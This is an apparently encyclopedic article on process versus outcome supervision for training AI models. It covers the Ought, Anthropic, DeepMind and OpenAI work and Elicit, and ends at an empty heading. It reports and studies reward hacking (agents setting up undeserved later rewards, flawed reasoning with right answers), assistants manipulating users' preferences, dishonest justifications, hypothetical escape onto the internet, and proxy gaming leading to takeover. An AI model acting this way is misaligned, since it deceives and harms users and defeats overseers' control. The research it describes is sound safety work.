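# The case for process supervision and the turn to outcome-rewarded reasoning models

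## Rewarding the answer and rewarding each step

Process supervision trains an AI system with feedback on each step of its work, judging the step on its merits rather than by what it leads to. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The choice between them became actively discussed in AI safety between 2021 and 2023. Researchers at the non-profit Ought and at the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that training on results alone teaches a system to get results by any means, and that developers should supervise the steps. The reasoning models that followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, nevertheless learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers.

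### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the new token added. A model usually writes out its working before it answers a problem, and this text is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Because the draws are random, a model that attempts the same problem a hundred times will produce many different traces, only some of which will end in the right answer.

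Reinforcement learning exploits this variation. Developers let the model write many solutions, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring solutions become more probable. They don't have to supply a correct solution for the model to imitate, but the model must first happen to produce one. The model is called a policy, written π. What it writes at point t is an action, aₜ, and all the text before that is the state, sₜ. An action can be a single token or a whole line of working. The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line as an action.

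The standard update follows the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives in this form:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the model's expected reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise it. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely in position sₜ. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better than average the action was. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size determines how strongly. E is an average over solutions sampled from the model.

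The sum over steps arises because the model writes a solution one step at a time. The probability of the whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The training update for a whole solution therefore has one term per step, and in the simplest version of the method, each term is multiplied by the reward for the whole solution.

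Raw rewards of 0 and 1 are a noisy signal, so developers usually subtract an average first. If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts then have an advantage of +0.75 and the six incorrect ones −0.25. Subtracting a baseline of this general kind reduces the noise, and Lambert shows that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action it is compared with.

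Outcome and process supervision differ in this formula in how Aₜ is calculated. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives both cases for GRPO, the algorithm the company later used for R1. With an outcome reward, every token in a solution has the same advantage, which is the solution's reward minus the average for its group of samples, divided by the group's standard deviation. With step rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so Aₜ differs from step to step.

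Some algorithms, such as PPO, train a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. Lambert notes that this gives every token its own value even when the only reward comes at the end. But if that reward depends only on the answer, the second network learns only from how answers are scored.

### A wrong step and a right answer

Take a bag with 16 red marbles and 48 blue ones. What fraction of the marbles is red, in lowest terms? Suppose a model writes:

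1. There are 16 + 48 = 64 marbles.
2. The red fraction is 16/64.
3. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the last step is invalid. Applying the same trick to the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the true value is 1/2. The table shows the learning signal for each step, assuming this was one of two correct answers in eight attempts and a labeller gives +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The step labels are not normalised, to keep the numbers simple.

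| Step | Outcome supervision | Step label on its own | Step label plus all later ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Adding the marbles | +0.75 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Writing the fraction | +0.75 | +1 | 0 |
| 3. Crossing out the 6s | +0.75 | −1 | −1 |

Under outcome supervision, the same signal makes both crossing out digits and the correct addition more likely. Correction can come only from other problems, where the trick gives a wrong answer. Outcome supervision can also penalize correct steps. If a model writes nine good lines and makes a mistake in the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely.

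The last column follows the *DeepSeekMath* arrangement, in which step rewards still give each step credit or blame for what follows. The second step is good but receives no credit because a bad step comes after it.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that most training methods for language models give every token the same signal and rely on averages over many samples to separate good steps from bad ones. This works because a step that tends to spoil answers appears more often in failed attempts, but it can be slow on hard problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, points out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one more attempt as failed adds little information. A step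 label shows where the error is.

The marbles example is invented, but real models do this. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on final answers. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12. The researchers chose this example because it was bad, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. To measure that, they used trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

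### Scoring solutions with a reward model

When the right answer is known, a short program can compare it with the model's answer and return a reward, called a verifiable reward. In 2023, no such program was available to judge whether a line of free-form algebra was sensible, and a genuinely new problem has no known answer to compare against. In those cases, developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's outputs.

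An outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM, learns only from whether the final answer was right. A process-supervised reward model, or PRM, learns from a label on each step. For OpenAI's PRM, people labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. The marble solution would count as correct in an ORM's training data, since the labels usually come from an automatic check of the answer. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own ORM labels.

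A PRM produces one probability per step, but comparing whole solutions takes a single number, so Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together. If the PRM gives the three marble steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 of being correct, the solution scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.37, an estimate of the chance that every step is correct. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since even twenty steps at 0.98 each multiply to only 0.67. The researchers also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, which would be 0.40 here, but the product was somewhat better at picking out correct solutions.

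The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N to test how reliable their reward models were. They also used PRMs to choose which solutions to send to labellers and to supply labels for smaller reward models, but they chose to leave reinforcement learning on the solution-writing model to later work. So "process supervision" in their paper means supervision of the reward model. This limits what the paper can show about training a model against step scores, because a model in training can adapt to its grader's mistakes.

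Such adaptation is one form of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Crossing out the 6s is a very mild example. A more familiar one is a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear because people rate such replies highly.

The safety worry is mostly about agentic optimization, the training pressure to choose whatever actions bring about a result, including actions nobody would approve. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant whose training rewards total user satisfaction over many conversations. It could learn to nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences would add nothing to the reward for the action that caused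 it. Uesato and colleagues also expect the difference between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller in mathematics than in other work. A wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, while manipulation may well help produce the rewarded result in other work.

Whether developers use a safer method depends partly on its alignment tax, the performance they lose or the extra cost they take on by using it. The tax is negative if the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's researchers reported a negative tax for process supervision in mathematics.

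### Three proposals with one name

Researchers have used "process supervision", or "process-based supervision", for at least three different proposals, and the safety claims behind them are not the same.

In a 2022 essay from Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun described process supervision as a way of building systems in which developers divide a task into parts that people understand and train each part on how well it does its own job. They argued that the whole system has much less room to learn to game a global score if people know what each part is for and nobody tunes the parts against that score. This argument depends on keeping the opaque stretches of computation short.

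The DeepMind and OpenAI experiments labelled reasoning steps as correct or incorrect. An ordinary neural network, not divided into separately trained parts, writes the whole trace, and people judge the lines. The claim is that training favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse. This claim is narrower because the labels cover only what the model writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the reasoning inside the network.

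The remaining proposal is to approve actions before their results are known. An overseer rates how good the system's proposed plan seems, and nothing that happens afterwards feeds back into the training. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, describes a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes on AI risk. In this version, a system could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose sending an email, and this would still count as process-based supervision as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours. The claimed safety benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system's thinking, is that training can never reinforce a harmful real-world strategy because it happened to work. Byrnes accepts that such training would still teach a system to make its proposals look somewhat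 better than they are.

These ideas are easy to confuse. Byrnes at first thought Karnofsky was relying on some limit to the opaque thinking between steps, which is closer to Ought's idea, and learned otherwise only through a 7,000-word comment thread.

Experiments also show the difference between labelling steps and approving actions in advance. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded agents at each step and trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning. In all three test environments, the agents learned to use early steps to set up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier actions, as in the last column of the marble table, so a step that looks harmless to its grader can still earn credit for the cheating it makes possible. When the researchers kept the step rewards but stopped passing later rewards back, the agents no longer learned these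 multi-step hacks.

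## The safety case made by Ought and Anthropic

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought in April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for supervising steps. They thought it would make AI useful for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, and that it would keep capable systems from gaming the measures people use to judge them. They claimed almost no originality and gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano, who had worked on training from human feedback at OpenAI, and Jonathan Uesato, first author of DeepMind's November 2022 paper on maths problems.

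### Tasks whose results come too late

A system that learns from outcomes needs a lot of them. Developers can easily find out whether someone kept watching a video or changed their mind in a short conversation, but not whether a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades was right or a policy on AI was wise. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe collecting outcome data for tasks like these as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". If developers could train AI only on outcomes, it would become good at persuasion long before it became good at long-range planning, and people would lack its help with the decisions that rapid AI progress forces on them.

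People sometimes trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

The main example in the essay is a literature review by someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. The person first specifies which kind of iron and which benefit they are asking about. They then search for papers and check whether each one addresses this question, had participants similar to themselves, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They drop any paper that fails a check and combine the rest into an answer. If no papers are left, they broaden the question and search again.

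Stuhlmüller and Byun admit this is far from a great process, but somebody could check any line of it today. Training on outcomes would mean waiting to see whether the supplements helped, and even then one person's experience with iron would be weak evidence.

The argument depends on people being able to break a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem in building such a system. After a century of practice, researchers mostly know how to do this for a literature review, but it is much less clear how to divide a thirty-year forecast into independent pieces.

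### Scores that stand in for what people want

The safety argument is clearest in another of their examples, a system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on business returns, which would reinforce whatever decisions look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each proposal.

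Suppose the advisor proposes hiding a product defect, the company does so, nobody finds out, and returns go up. Training on returns would then make the advisor more likely to propose concealment again, while a supervisor who understood the proposal would have marked it down at the start. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise, in which the system imitates human choices but uses predicted returns to pick between options that look about equally good. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based training.

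Returns are a proxy for what the owners presumably want, which is a company that prospers without doing harm they would object to if they understood it. Nobody knows how to turn that into a score, and any score people can write down will sometimes fail to separate things that seem good from things that are good. A weak optimizer rarely finds those cases, but a strong one searches more widely. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier way to get a high score, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a strong optimizer will eventually do it. They think the end result could be a takeover by AI systems.

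Stuhlmüller and Byun's claim about proxies is hard to dispute, but their claim about eventual gaming needs more support than they give it. A system has to find the harmful strategy during training, and the strategy has to keep earning reward after people have tried to detect and penalize it. Stuhlmüller and Byun assume that systems will become too capable for these checks to work. They had little evidence for this in 2022 because, as they acknowledged, AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics.

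Their remedy is to divide the system into parts that people understand, and to build each part based on arguments that it will fill its role well. Because no part is rewarded for raising the overall score, training never reinforces cheating to raise it. They call this "safety by construction", meaning that the assurance comes from how people build the system rather than from watching how it behaves afterwards.

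Naming a system's parts after their intended roles doesn't guarantee that they work as the names suggest. MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how it will change and a third that evaluates it. But DeepMind trained all three together to maximise reward, so the network that supposedly models the game only has to be useful to the other two and need not model the game in a way a person would recognise.

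The phrase "Safety by construction" is also stronger than the text under it, where Stuhlmüller and Byun say only that people "may be able to avoid" the failure this way.

### Christiano's overseer and factored cognition

The business supervisor has to judge proposals from a system that may come to know more than the supervisor does. Christiano had been working on this problem since the mid-2010s. He proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and then take the action with the highest estimated rating.

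Christiano argued that such an agent would fail gracefully. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, and people will probably notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to work against its users and hide the problem. But this design limits the agent's ability, because the agent takes only actions that look good both to itself and to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

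Christiano proposed addressing this limit by making the overseer more capable, a method he called iterated amplification. *Factored Cognition*, which describes an earlier Ought research project, explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, and you would probably fail. But suppose you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If each copy also has 100 assistants, that adds 10,000 people, and another level adds a million.

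No one has such assistants, so the plan was to train them. People would do many small tasks, a model would learn to imitate those people, and copies of the model would serve as the assistants for harder tasks. Ought calls this factored cognition, which means breaking thought into small, mostly independent tasks done by workers who don't know the overall problem.

Before it turned to language models, Ought ran experiments to test whether thought does break up like this. In one, which it wrote up in January 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by spotting implausible steps. This is encouraging, but arguments about film reviews are much simpler than arguments about supersymmetry.

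### Summarising a book in pieces

By the time Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote their essay, OpenAI had built a system along these lines. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Christiano was one of the project's two managers. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

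A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, the program joined the summaries, and the model summarised the joined text, repeating until one summary was left. Each round shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten, so three rounds could bring 100,000 words down to a few hundred. The people giving feedback compared summaries only with the text they were made from, either a passage or a set of earlier summaries, so they didn't need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

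The training also met Ought's condition about local roles, because the researchers treated every summary as a separate task and passed no reward from one to another. Much the same restriction later stopped agents from learning multi-step hacks in Google DeepMind's experiments.

The researchers tested the system by having two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored six, and over 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were considerably better on average. A reader who doubted a claim in a summary could often trace it down through the tree to the original passage.

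The faults came largely from the decomposition. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage, without the context, and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Summaries may also leave out a small detail that turns out to matter 200 pages later, as in a detective story. Mistakes also accumulated from one level of the tree to the next, and full-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level. More training at higher levels didn't fix this, and the researchers could only guess why.

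So people can supervise a task that none of them has time to do, with some loss of quality. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety, because a model that summarises novels has few opportunities to gain from doing harm. It does show why developers would feel pressure to abandon local feedback. A reward for the whole summary, passed down the tree, could teach the model which small details to carry up from the lower levels. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers could "almost always" improve a given metric by training a system end to end, after which its parts would soon lose their separate meanings.

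### The black box inside each step

Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that neural networks are "always in the outcomes-based regime to some extent", which bears directly on safety by construction. Training adjusts each layer to make the whole network work well, and no one specifies what any layer should do. For example, the book summariser's tree of summaries is a process, but each summary in it is an outcome, because the trainers compared finished summaries and never supervised how the network produced them.

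Byrnes objected to process-based supervision on the same ground in 2023. He imagined asking an AI system to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors in some cars. The system repeatedly thinks, prints a proposed step and carries it out. The printouts look like a process that people can follow, but each one results from thinking that nobody saw, during which the system could be working out how to escape onto the internet. Byrnes called the "process-based" label "almost a shell game". He argued that developers have a plan for getting sensible printouts but can only hope that nothing else is going on.

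Ought's reply, in effect, is to keep the unseen stretches short. Stuhlmüller and Byun were concerned about inner alignment failures, in which a model learns aims other than those its developers were training for. They thought such failures were most likely in models that could hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow. A part with little computing power and memory is less able to hide that much knowledge. Byrnes was mainly writing about Karnofsky's version of the idea, so he did not assess Ought's, but he was open to the argument that a language model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it outputs its next token.

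A later Ought paper, *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023), gives a further partial answer. It points out that when a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. Developers can instead have one call to the model write the reasoning and a separate call answer from that text, with no other information that would let it solve the task. The written reasoning must then have contributed to the answer, though this doesn't show what happened inside the call that wrote it.

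The construction therefore gives assurance about how the parts connect, but assurance about what happens inside a part depends on the argument that the part is too limited to do harm. That argument weakens as models improve. Reppert and colleagues expected better models to make process supervision more feasible, because they would do their component tasks more reliably. But a model that can do more in one call can presumably also conceal more. Developers would have to keep dividing tasks into smaller pieces or use components much weaker than the best available models, and either would add to the alignment tax.

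One reader of the essay questioned whether understandable parts add up to an understandable system. He thought that knowing what outcome an AI system had been optimized for, and in what environment, would let him predict its failures better than he could predict those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. On that view, people should spend their limited time on specifying outcomes better. The argument will be persuasive to anyone who has maintained old software, but it works best for failures that show up in testing. Ought was worried about a system that scores well because it has gamed the test.

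### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took up the idea in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. The paper compares two ways of learning a skill. A learner can keep trying new strategies until one succeeds, or can work with an expert coach who corrects their methods. With a coach, success during practice may hardly matter. Anthropic called the second way process-oriented learning and claimed it had three safety benefits, "at least on a conceptual level".

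One argument for process supervision was that human experts would continue to understand the steps AI systems take, because a system would have to justify a step to people before they encouraged it. This holds only if the justifications are honest. Training that rewards convincing justifications can reward dishonest ones once a system knows more than the people judging it.

Anthropic also expected that systems would not be rewarded for succeeding in "inscrutable or pernicious ways", since the reward would depend only on how effective and comprehensible their processes were. Coaches can judge a method's effectiveness from experience, but if they judge it by whether the method worked, outcomes will again influence the training.

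The remaining benefit concerned intermediate goals such as deception or acquiring resources. Training on outcomes reinforces these goals whenever they help. Under process-oriented learning, people or their stand-ins would see the individual steps and give negative feedback on those that pursued such goals. This is an advantage over checking only answers, as long as the deception is visible in the steps.

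Anthropic's proposal concerned the training signal and, unlike Ought's, did not require small, separately trained parts. It could therefore be used to train a single large network, and Byrnes's objection is stronger against such a network than against Ought's design.

Anthropic still endorsed the approach strongly. It wrote that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to ease "a host of issues with advanced AI systems", and that the approach "may be the most promising path" to AI that is safe and open to inspection, at least until its abilities somewhat exceed those of people. It backed neither statement with an experiment. A few paragraphs earlier, it had written that scaling supervision, or getting AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems, "may be the most promising approach" for systems that exceed human abilities. Process-oriented learning was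 one of six lines of research in the document, and Anthropic described its plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change. It also wanted to learn what goes wrong when developers mix the two kinds of training, so it had not ruled out using outcomes.

### What became of Ought and Elicit

Ought was trying to show that process supervision could support a product. Its research assistant, Elicit, searches academic papers and answers questions about them. In 2022, Ought described Elicit's architecture as "based on supervising reasoning processes, not outcomes".

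Reppert and colleagues showed how this worked in practice in January 2023. Developers split a question into steps for a language model, ran the steps on papers for which they already had correct answers, and used a visual record of every model call to find the step that had failed. They then improved that step and tried again. One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's existing method tried to find the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. In all 14 trials it misclassified, it had missed the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. The developers had the model check every paragraph and, separately, list the trial's groups and decide whether any looked like a placebo group.

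| Task | Test cases | Existing method | After refining the steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, though the result for placebo descriptions rests on only 20 cases. The records of model calls also showed that nearly all the improvement in classification came from checking every paragraph, and almost none from the reasoning about trial groups. Accuracy figures could not have shown this. A simple keyword search reached 94% on classification but only 10% on describing the placebo.

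These results support Ought's claim that visible steps make errors easier to find and fix. They don't test its claim about tasks without outcome data, because the developers always had the correct answer and used it to decide which steps to change. Outcomes therefore guided the work, although people made the changes by hand and could still understand each step. Ought also relied heavily on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, so it controlled how the model's calls fitted together but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

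Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation, and that most of its staff had moved there. Christiano was one of the three board members who made the decision. The board said it approved the sale because Elicit could raise money and grow. Elicit had already raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month. Ought kept a stake in the company, expected its own operations to be minimal for several years, and said it might resume them if Elicit returned profits.

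The staff who moved to Elicit kept to the principle, at least at first. In October 2023, Elicit named its work on process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety. Its product for systematic reviews still follows a fixed sequence like the one in the iron example, and in 2026 Elicit described it as traceable and "auditable at every step". The company also measures each stage separately. Across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, it reported 95% recall for its searches, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full papers and 96% for extracting data.

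In December 2025, Elicit launched a platform for AI agents because, it said, systematic reviews are too rigid for questions involving regulatory filings or company announcements (Elicit, 2025). It said the agents would uphold its values of "systematicity and transparency". An agent that chooses its own steps doesn't in itself contradict Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 essay, which allowed for systems that divide up tasks as they go.

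Their safety argument depends on the feedback used to train the agent, and the fact that people can audit a step does not mean that the agent was trained on their judgements of it. Elicit describes the software around its current Research Agent as "trained to avoid reasoning mistakes", which could mean feedback on individual steps or on finished answers. Since September 2026, Elicit has also let users set the agent recurring tasks, in which it finds new evidence, updates their work and reports back, so a person reviews the work after the agent has done it.

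## Two experiments on mathematics: DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same model with process supervision and with outcome supervision and compared the results, which neither Ought nor Anthropic had done. Lightman and colleagues ran a larger comparison at OpenAI six months later. DeepMind found that the two methods produced about the same number of right answers but differed in how often the reasoning behind them was sound. OpenAI found that step labels also led to more right answers. Both teams worked on mathematics, where a program can easily check answers.

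### How DeepMind set up its comparison

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 of the problems and tested it on 1,319. They used only one dataset because finding people who can judge the reasoning is expensive. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the training labels from four who disagreed too often with other annotators.

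The annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing that step. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers also wanted a corrected version of each bad step, but gave this up because they couldn't explain the task precisely enough.

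Some models first learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the model copies the reasoning along with the answer. Other models started with only five worked examples in their prompt and learned everything else from final answers. The second approach needs much less human writing, because an answer takes one to four tokens per problem and a full solution takes hundreds.

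From there, the researchers used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a filter picks out the good ones, the model trains to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. They tried three filters:

- **Final-answer training.** The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, and the filter keeps solutions that reach the right answer.
- **ORM training.** The model writes 96 solutions, and the filter keeps the one that the outcome-supervised reward model scores highest.
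- **PRM training.** The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, and the filter keeps the one that the process-supervised reward model scores highest. The model continues from that step until it reaches an answer or has written 15 steps.

The researchers had so few annotated solutions that they built the PRM by starting from the finished ORM and training it further on the human step labels.

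### Right answers and sound reasoning

In the tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common answer and picked one of its solutions at random. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, took the one with the highest total, and kept its best-scoring solution. The table gives the share of problems answered incorrectly and the trace error among correct answers.

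| Starting point | Further training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples | Final-answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples | Final-answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
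| Human solutions | Final-answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison between learning from answers and learning from reasoning. The models got almost the same share of problems wrong (23.5% against 22.3%), but the one trained on answers was much more likely to reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Anyone who cared only about answers would have preferred final-answer training because it needed so little human input.

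Uesato and colleagues instead emphasize the gap between 12.4% trace error, which they give as the best result from training directly on final answers, and 3.8% for the PRM-trained model. They conclude that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. But these two models also had different starting points. Another model began with human solutions, was trained on final answers and had an ORM choose its output, and its trace error was 3.7%. So the human solutions and the reward model seem to explain much of the difference, and the choice of training loop may explain rather little.

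The trace error rates are also noisy. Two people checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. The low end of each range counts only solutions where both found an error, and the high end counts those where either did. The two checkers agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so much of that agreement could be chance. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. The general pattern is still fairly convincing because it appears both with and without a reward model.

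Sound reasoning had a practical benefit too. When the researchers let a model trained on human solutions skip the 30% of problems on which the PRM was least confident, its share of wrong answers fell roughly fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For a model trained on final answers, the share fell only threefold when it could skip as many problems. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when right answers usually come with right steps, but they didn't test this explanation.

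Right answers with bad reasoning were still common in the open models of 2024. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check Llama and Qwen models' solutions to three sets of competition problems. For the model they tested on all three sets, flawed reasoning behind right answers became more common as the problems got harder. Using a reward model to choose among up to 256 solutions did not eliminate the problem. Their standard was stricter than DeepMind's because they also counted large jumps in an argument as flaws. They did not test the newer models that write very long reasoning traces.

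### How an outcome-trained reward model learned to check steps

For models that started from five examples, trace error was 12.4% after final-answer training. It fell to 5.5% when Uesato and colleagues replaced the answer check with the ORM's score. The drop is odd because the ORM had itself learned only from answer checks.

The ORM predicts after every step whether the solution will end in the right answer. In training, all the steps of a solution have the same label. If a model writes four correct lines and then makes an error in the fifth that leads to a wrong answer, all five lines are labelled "incorrect", though a person would mark the first four as correct. On 162 annotated solutions, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

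Part of the reason is presumably that an ORM can't predict a slip that hasn't happened yet, so after four good lines it predicts success. But there must be another reason, because the researchers saw the same pattern when they looked only at the last step. There, the two kinds of label differ only when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and in those cases the ORM more often predicted "incorrect". Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to check whether steps look right more easily than it can learn to work out the answer itself.

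An ORM therefore rejects some solutions that pass an answer check by luck, and a model trained on the solutions it selects learns fewer faulty reasoning steps. This experiment achieved that without human step labels, which weakens the case for paying people to write them. Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from the result, because wrong steps in school arithmetic rarely lead to right answers, so sound steps are a good predictor of a right answer.

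Later work supports their explanation. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to read a solution, write out their reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the solution was correct. The reward depended only on that last prediction. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions. A model trained on the human step labels that OpenAI released in 2023 scored 56.5. The gap between the two graders can't be credited to the kind of label alone, because they started from different base models and the newer one scored higher even before its training. But the newer grader's improvement does show how much outcome labels can help when a grader reasons in writing before it decides.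 When the researchers had a similar model output its labels without any written reasoning, training improved its step-checking by less than one point.

The method can also fail. One older model in the study quickly became better at predicting whether solutions were correct, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was correct.

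### Tampering, and the limits of school arithmetic

The safety argument in the DeepMind paper is mainly about tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it receives, as when an assistant nudges its users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Rating each action by itself removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't prevent tampering.

Uesato and colleagues argue that if developers kept rewarding outcomes and penalised only the tampering they noticed, subtler tampering could remain. It is hard to measure whether a system has changed what its users want, and decisions that look innocent one at a time can have large effects together.

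Process feedback is also harder to provide, because the people giving it have to understand the work. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring each layout's area and power consumption, but judging the individual design decisions takes an expert in chip design. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that rule, a maths system whose users want only correct answers should learn from outcomes.

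GSM8K could not test the argument about tampering, because a model that solves word problems has no users to manipulate and no access to its own grading. As a single mathematics dataset, it also could not test the warning that mathematics understates the difference between process and outcome supervision.

The 2026 results on graders partly fit this warning. Fan and colleagues also trained graders on tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, and the gains were much smaller. Their 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. Agents often fail because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. But these results measure how well a grader can locate mistakes, and are little evidence of whether agents trained on outcomes would manipulate anyone.

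### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

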